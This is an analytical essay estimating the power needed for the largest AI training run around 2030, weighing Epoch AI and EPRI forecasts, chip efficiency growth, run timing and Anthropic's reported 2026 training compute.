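Newer data from Epoch AI allow a rough check. According to *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year. Computing capacity per watt has therefore grown about 43% a year, but rounding the doubling times to whole months would alone allow anything from 26% to 63%.

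### Which year's chips

The H100 came out in September 2022, and 22 months later Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. With the same delay, a model released in the summer of 2030 would be trained on chips released in autumn 2028, about when NVIDIA's Feynman is due. That is six years after the H100, which matches Epoch's six years of growth.

The delay between a chip's release and its use in the run could easily be a year longer or shorter. If efficiency grows 28% a year, the run would need 6.5 GW on chips from 2027, 5.1 GW on chips from 2028 and 4.0 GW on chips from 2029. Chips from 2030 would lower this to 3.1 GW but would arrive too late for a long run that year.

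A longer run must start earlier to end on the same date, so it has to use older chips. A run three times as long as Llama's 72 days would have to start 144 days earlier, when chips would be about 10% less efficient at 28% annual growth in efficiency. Very large clusters may also combine several generations of chips. Pilz and colleagues put xAI's Colossus at about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the newer H200s. If half of a run's operations ran on chips half as efficient as the rest, the run would need 50% more power than one using only the better chips.

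The date of the training run matters even more than the date of the chip. EPRI's calculation covers five years from the beginning of 2025, so its range of 4 to 16 GW applies to the beginning of 2030. Another year of 2.6x growth would raise the median from 9.5 GW to 25 GW by the end of 2030.

### Efficiency can increase computation instead

Both forecasts calculate a run's power from an assumed amount of computation. EPRI warns that the available power may also determine the amount of computation. If power is the limiting resource, a developer with better chips will train a larger model on the same electricity. At a fixed 5 GW, raising efficiency growth from 28% to 40% would increase the run from 2.0 × 10²⁹ to 3.3 × 10²⁹ operations.

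Developers might use part of the gain for each purpose. Suppose that when efficiency rises by a factor of G, the run's computation rises by a factor of G^s, where s is between 0 and 1. Power then changes by a factor of G^(s−1). With s = 0, moving from 26% to 55% annual efficiency growth cuts power 3.5-fold, as in the table. With s = 0.5, it cuts power 1.9-fold, and with s = 1 it has no effect on power.

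Budgets could produce a similar result. EPRI notes that operations per watt have grown about 40% a year and operations per dollar about 30%, so the power needed per dollar of chips has changed little. It also cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4x a year. These figures imply that power grows 2.4 × 1.3/1.4 = 2.2x a year, which is the historical rate. If budgets determine the size of a run, efficiency gains reduce its power only to the extent that they exceed gains in operations per dollar.

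EPRI defends its approach by noting that training computation has grown about 4x a year since 2018, despite many changes in the industry. Larger runs also need more data and preliminary experiments, which better chips don't immediately provide. Developers' plans for multi-gigawatt data centers suggest that they don't yet treat their current power supply as fixed. These are good reasons to set s below 1 in the short term, but they weaken toward 2030, when power may be harder to obtain.

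The same difficulty affects training times. Epoch AI acknowledges that if runs can't get much longer, developers may accept slower growth in computation instead of building larger clusters. It therefore also extrapolates power directly from its historical growth of 2.2x a year, which gives about 4 GW in 2030 without a separate assumption about chip efficiency.

### Whether training computation still grows 4x a year

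The strongest evidence against Epoch's compute assumption comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Epoch's path from Llama 3.1 405B would have put the largest runs at about 6 × 10²⁶ operations by mid-2026.

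A run of 10²⁶ operations would have needed about 71 MW on Llama's hardware and schedule. With B200s at 8-bit precision and the same overhead and utilization, it would need about 22 MW, less than Llama's training run needed. If the largest run of 2026 were only 10²⁶ operations and the largest runs grew 4.1x a year, the largest run of 2030 would use 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations, and Epoch's method would give 0.8 GW.

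A statement about most models doesn't support that strong a conclusion. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes the reinforcement learning done after initial training, so uncounted later training can't explain the gap. But a commenter replied in the same discussion that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The forecasts are about the largest run in each period, and according to EPRI, Grok-3 had already used about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in February 2025.

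Anthropic may also be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. Better algorithms have not slowed the growth of computation in the past, but the new figures show that a developer can stay at the frontier without following the 4.1x path in every model.

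Smaller training runs don't mean Anthropic needs less power overall. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which also covers experiments and serving customers. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned AI supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. They project that the leading machine will need 9 GW in 2030, but a single training run might use only part of that power.

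The efficiency rate therefore affects forecasts of single runs less than the compute assumption does. If training computation grew 3x a year from 2024 instead of 4.1x, the 2030 run would be 6.5 times smaller and would need about 0.8 GW, assuming Epoch's fourfold gain in chip efficiency. Raising chip efficiency growth from 26% to 55% a year would cut power by only a factor of 3.5.
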